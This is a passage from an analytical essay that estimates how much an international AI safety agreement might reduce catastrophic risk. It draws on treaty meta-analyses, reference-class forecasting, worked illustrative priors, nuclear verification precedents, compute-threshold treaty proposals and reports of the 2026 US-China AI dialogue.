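### Objections to the pooled results

Averaging such different studies may not produce a meaningful number. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson make this objection to meta-analysis in general in *Meaningless Means* (2022). In their example, walking can bring a person closer to the kitchen, burn calories or lead off a cliff, and we would learn nothing about walking from an average of the three. They also warn that including invalid studies makes the average invalid, because the errors don't necessarily cancel out.

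In partial defence of Hoffman and colleagues, they expected large differences between studies, so they reported results by field and looked for features that might explain those differences. It is also reasonable to ask whether treaties usually move outcomes in the intended direction, even if the outcomes differ. But a group of treaties can still average near zero when one of them works very well.

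A more serious problem is that the original studies may have misjudged the treaties. Members of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour and worse human rights practices after joining. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign for diplomatic rewards. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu, who co-wrote the NPT study, argues that members of human rights treaties probably appear to commit more abuses because of the kinds of governments that join. In his view, the treaties did not cause the abuses. Such selection can make a treaty look harmful, just as it can make one look effective.

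*Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, a study of three agreements on air pollution, lists spillovers and anticipation as two other problems that tend to hide a treaty's real effects. A spillover occurs when a treaty also changes what outsiders do. For example, cheaper CFC substitutes would have helped countries outside the Montreal Protocol, and so reduced the difference between them and its members. Anticipation occurs when governments act before a treaty takes effect, as the United States may have done before START I. A comparison that starts when the treaty takes effect misses those early changes.

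Anticipation might also explain why Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects when researchers evaluated treaties soon after signature. Poirier thinks negotiations may change behaviour by drawing public attention and bringing governments into contact. But governments may also sign treaties after they have already decided to change course.

The review probably shows that large effects are uncommon outside trade and finance, or at least hard to detect. It does not show that most of these treaties achieved nothing. Its sample is also small, and it is far from random because researchers are more likely to study treaties that are important or have good data. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* mistakenly describes the review as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, which is roughly the number of treaties that exist.

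### How famous successes inflate the average

Suppose that in a hypothetical set of ten treaties, two reduce the harm they address by 60%, three reduce it by 10%, and five have no effect. The average reduction is 15%, but someone who studies only the two famous successes will expect 60%. Including ten other attempts that failed during negotiations lowers the average to 7.5%. SALT II and START II are real examples of attempts that came close to succeeding but never took effect.

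Publication bias adds to the problem. Suppose a treaty's true effect is a 10% reduction, and many researchers estimate it with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If journals publish only reductions that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which here means at least 19.6%, the published estimates will average about 25%. If journals do prefer successes, the weak pooled results of Hoffman and colleagues are more striking, because the published studies should already overstate the effects of treaties.

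Even a well-known treaty can go many years without a good test of its effects. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* notes that researchers had shown many tobacco policies work, but no quasi-experimental study had tested whether adopting the treaty reduced smoking worldwide.

A fairer sample would include regimes with weaker records:

- The Kyoto Protocol has no clear record of success, and the researchers Tiwari and Ngo describe the studies of its effects as inconclusive.
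- The Paris Agreement, which followed Kyoto, lost the United States on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes.
- The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a member.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but they can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which was deadlocked over Syria's use of chemical weapons (*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives this as an example of how enforcement can fail).
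- The Sofia Protocol required its members to control nitrogen oxides, but it did less well in the pooled results than the trade and finance treaties, Down To Earth reports.

Failures need to be compared with what would have happened without the agreement, just as successes do. The Soviet programme shows that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain one powerful member, but not how many other governments would have developed biological weapons without the convention.

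## What the record suggests about the effect of an AI agreement

To estimate the effect of a future AI agreement, a forecaster can start from what similar agreements achieved. Planners call this reference-class forecasting. *The outside view*, an online text on decision-making, describes the steps that researchers Dan Lovallo and Daniel Kahneman recommend. The forecaster chooses a set of comparable past cases, finds out how their results varied, and decides where in that range the new case belongs.

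The American Planning Association encourages planners to use the method for non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Someone planning a railway can compare the budgets of past railways with their final costs. Treaties have no such record, because every estimate of a treaty's effect depends on a baseline that an analyst had to assume.

The choice of cases can also change the answer a great deal. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used five sets of past agreements to forecast how long the United States and China would take to negotiate rules on training advanced AI. The average negotiating time ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 years for richer countries' nuclear inspection agreements. The weighted average was 4.5 years, but it would have been 3.3 years without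 the inspection agreements, which had a weight of only 20%. *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's advice to try more than one reference class and to think harder if they disagree.

Estimates of the size of a treaty's effect vary widely. The NPT study found an 83% reduction, while the pooled studies of security and environmental treaties found no measurable effect. The studies also measured different things, so any range a forecaster draws from them is largely a matter of judgement.

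### A worked example

A prior is a forecaster's starting estimate, made before considering what is special about the new case. Here it is the proportion by which a signed agreement would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. All the numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Reduction in risk | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 points |
| 30% | 30% | 9 points |
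| None | 60% | 0 points |
| Mean | | 18% |

The most likely result is no effect, but the mean effect is 18%. If the forecaster rules out a success as large as 90% for AI and moves its 10% probability to "none", the mean falls to 9%. In a class of ten treaties, a 10% chance corresponds to one treaty, so half of the estimate depends on whether one famous success, such as the Montreal Protocol, belongs in the class.

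An agreement could also make a catastrophe more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two competing countries in which some rules that slow only the leader's AI development lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader late in the process, and the other country catches up when AI is already very capable. The next table moves 10 percentage points from "none" to a harmful outcome.

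| Possible harm | Mean reduction | Mean without the 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| 10% chance that risk rises by 30% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% chance that risk doubles | 8% | −1% |

In the bottom right cell, the agreement slightly increases the risk on average. An agreement can reduce the risk by at most 100%, but it can increase a low risk by more than that, so even a small chance of serious harm deserves attention.

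These figures assume that governments sign the agreement. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* puts the chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously at about 40%, even after the public and policymakers had become very worried about AI. If all such negotiations succeeded, a mean reduction of 18% from a signed agreement would shrink to about 7% after accounting for the 40% chance that serious negotiations happen.

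The forecaster can then adjust the prior for the features of AI. Suppose that 20% of the treaties that cut risk by 90% lacked good substitutes, as did 50% of those that cut it by 30% and 80% of those with no effect. If AI has no good substitute, the new probabilities are in the ratio 2 to 15 to 48 (10 × 0.2, 30 × 0.5 and 60 × 0.8), or 3%, 23% and 74%. The expected cut in risk falls from 18% to about 10%.

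Too few treaties have been studied well for anyone to know the real shares. Many features also occur together, so a forecaster who adjusted for each one separately would count some evidence twice.

### How researchers have used the precedents

Most researchers who apply the history of arms control to AI ask whether an agreement is possible, and few ask how much it would achieve. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws mostly hopeful lessons from nuclear weapons. He argues that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. But he expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to accidents and thinks promises of "meaningful human control" offer too little protection.

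In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) examined three types of nuclear treaty: non-proliferation, arsenal limits and test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each type. Weaker systems did fail, and the IAEA missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments overcame with nuclear weapons. Engineers would first need ways to inspect AI chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments would also need to start with a limited inspection system they could expand quickly, as the superpowers did by inspecting intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

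Baker's evidence on the strongest systems is encouraging but limited, because few countries have tested them. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a nuclear weapons programme while under the IAEA's stronger inspections. He also leaves open whether an AI treaty would be desirable.

The strongest verification systems are also unusual. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A forecaster who looks only at the INF Treaty and START would therefore expect much better inspections than most agreements have had.

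Other writers doubt the comparison with weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that arms control succeeds when governments consider a weapon more horrible than useful and can limit it. AI is harder to limit than most weapons because it has so many civilian uses, and CNAS compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, reports that some researchers expect several overlapping institutions instead of one central treaty.

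Recent proposals borrow from the precedents more directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train an AI system:

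- Above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, it would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a system freely.

The coalition would track AI chips and keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. It would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades and admit that it would sacrifice useful AI and give governments powers they could abuse. They argue racing ahead is more dangerous, but do not estimate how much their treaty would reduce the risk. They say only that a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially or might not be enough.

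*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys START, the NPT, the ABM Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and several other agreements, and finds that none set specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. That mattered little for CFCs, which nobody expected to need again, but under most AI proposals, development would eventually resume. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them.

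### Published estimates of the benefit

Gan's paper is one of the few to state an effect size. It uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which unrestricted development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%, a relative reduction of 47%.

Gan describes these numbers as judgements made for an example and uses them to set up the model. They are not based on the record of past treaties, and they apply to rules that work as designed. If such rules had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of working and otherwise did nothing, the mean reduction would be 19%, close to the 18% in the worked example.

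Other economists estimate the value of removing the risk, but not whether an agreement could remove it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that people should be willing to give up at least 70% of their consumption each year to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. An agreement that reduced that risk by 18%, to 8.2%, would be worth much less.

The economist Charles Jones starts from a far lower risk, arguing in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would justify economically large measures. At $10 million per death avoided, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. An agreement expected to cut that risk by 18% would be worth $18,000 per person, and one expected to cut it by 9% would be worth $9,000. Even a pessimistic prior could therefore justify a costly agreement, as long as the risk is really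 1% and the agreement is unlikely to make it worse.

*Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no reasonable choice of numbers counts against a pause. The post puts such a high value on a future in which AI goes well that even a loss of a billion billion dollars from bad AI hardly affects the result. With stakes that large, a tiny increase in the chance of a good future would justify a long delay. But a pause would be just as clearly wrong if it slightly lowered that chance, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The argument therefore depends on whether a pause would raise the chance at all, which the treaty record leaves uncertain.

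Sceptics begin with the benefits that would be lost by slowing AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks". He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it threatens humanity's existence.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that the precautionary principle in international law calls for cost-effective measures, not for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. Sunstein takes a similar view of catastrophic risks. This answers the demand for a full cost-benefit analysis, but governments would still need to know which measures work, because an agreement that does nothing is not cost-effective even if it is cheap.

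### How far the record transfers to AI

The table compares AI with the two older cases. The last two columns are judgements about how each feature should change the prior.

| Feature | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on the prior | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the harm | Strong by 1988 | Strong since 1945 | Experts divided | Lowers it | Moderate |
| Substitutes | Known but undeveloped | Allies' protection, for some | Existing and specialised AI | Lowers it | Fairly high |
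| Number of producers | Few companies | Few governments | Few companies, mostly in two countries | Raises it | Moderate |
| Ease of detection | Factories and gas in the air | Missiles and test explosions | Chips countable, research easy to hide | Unclear | Low |
| Private developers | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Lowers it slightly | Low |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Very fast | Lowers it | High |
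| Benefits forgone | Small | Small | Possibly very large | Lowers it | Fairly high |

**Agreement on the harm.** Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Many researchers are therefore concerned, but they are far from a consensus. Finke argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

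This difference may affect whether governments sign an agreement more than how well it works afterwards. If the United States and China accepted strict limits on AI, they would presumably already be convinced of the danger. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so governments can reach an agreement without full certainty.

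*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies, scientific consensus and help for countries that would bear high costs among the conditions for the Montreal Protocol's success. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes putting the most advanced AI research under one international body, cites the switch from CFCs to HFCs as a precedent. Refrigerators still keep food cold with the new coolant, but a company barred from building a more capable AI system has to do without whatever that system would have added.

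The treaty by Scher and colleagues would still allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which would meet some of the demand. Safety research might also produce a less dangerous way to build advanced AI, but researchers have no list of candidates comparable to the CFC substitutes that chemists already knew in 1987.

The small number of producers is the best reason for optimism about an AI agreement. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. An agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger at first. The pooled treaty studies also found larger effects among small groups.

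The advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues think that if only the two countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The treaty would then need wider membership or a way to keep chips from outsiders.

AI data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find most of them and count the chips inside. They would find it harder to tell what the chips were doing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while researchers have no comparable test for whether an AI system could cause harm.

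A limit on computation avoids part of this problem because inspectors can check it without understanding the system. Research is much easier to hide than a data centre. To detect it, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. Whistleblowers can be effective but slow. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), but by then it had violated the treaty for years.

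Private companies develop most advanced AI, so governments would have to pass laws to bind them, whereas the superpowers controlled the missiles they agreed to destroy. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for lifting an agreement's limits, whether or not the danger has passed. Chemical companies' response to the Montreal Protocol suggests this problem is manageable, at least if companies believe the rules will also bind their competitors.

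Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. Their treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations and allows it without monitoring below 10²². At that rate, developers would close this hundredfold gap in a little over four years, and could then get the results of a banned training run while staying within the unmonitored limit. Past agreements took about that long to negotiate, so limits chosen at the start of talks could be far too loose by the end. The proposal therefore also restricts research, which would be the hardest part to check.

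In Gan's model, a pause also becomes harder to sustain because both countries keep accumulating chips. The more chips they have, the faster either could advance if it secretly resumed development, and the less time the other would have to discover this and respond. Deterring such a move takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries.

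| Conditions in Gan's model | How long a pause remains worthwhile for both |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also commit to safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not even at the start |

These periods come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts. But none of these conditions would support a pause as long as the five years the AI Futures Project has proposed. No comparable process weakened the Montreal Protocol. CFC makers did not get better at cheating every month, and research made compliance easier.

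Finke's recommendation on withdrawal reflects the different timescale of AI. He suggests a notice period of only four months, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. With a longer period, members might be unable to respond before an outsider caught up. A short period also makes it easier for a member to leave in a crisis.

**Benefits forgone.** Giving up CFCs cost little compared with the expected benefits, and few people lost anything useful when the superpowers scrapped missiles. Finke assumes that governments would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth. The prospect of that growth would give every member a reason to cheat or withdraw, so it lowers an agreement's expected reduction in risk as well as raising its cost.

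Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected loss from an AI catastrophe is $100 trillion. A mean reduction of 18% is then worth $18 trillion, and one of 9% is worth $9 trillion. If slowing AI forgoes $12 trillion in benefits, the agreement has a net gain of $6 trillion in the first case and a net loss of $3 trillion in the second. So whether the agreement is worth having can depend on whether the reference class includes its one famous success.

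A pause would delay many of these benefits without destroying them, and an agreement aimed only at the most dangerous systems would sacrifice less. But a halt becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because one of several decades would deny the benefits to many people alive today.

Speed and forgone benefits seem the most important of these differences, and the older cases had little comparable to either. They are good reasons to start with lower expectations for an AI agreement than the ozone regime or START would suggest. The small number of producers partly offsets this, especially if governments act before more countries can build advanced AI.

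### Agreements in late 2026

No AI agreement yet resembles the regimes whose costs and benefits analysts have assessed. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy was the first legally binding international treaty on AI, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It is a framework convention, which sets out general obligations and leaves the details to later agreements.

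In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which contain nearly the same commitments, although the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". When they announced the channel, the governments had not said when it would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

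On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the US and China had established an AI dialogue. He expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. The statements mention no limits on AI development and no inspections, so estimates for the Montreal Protocol or START are almost no help in predicting what this arrangement will achieve.

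The closest nuclear counterpart to a US-China AI incident channel is the crisis communications network that experts ranked highly in the 2024 survey. An AI channel would probably do less at first, because a government can report only the incidents it knows about. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said that both countries would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then agree on which incidents to share with each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.
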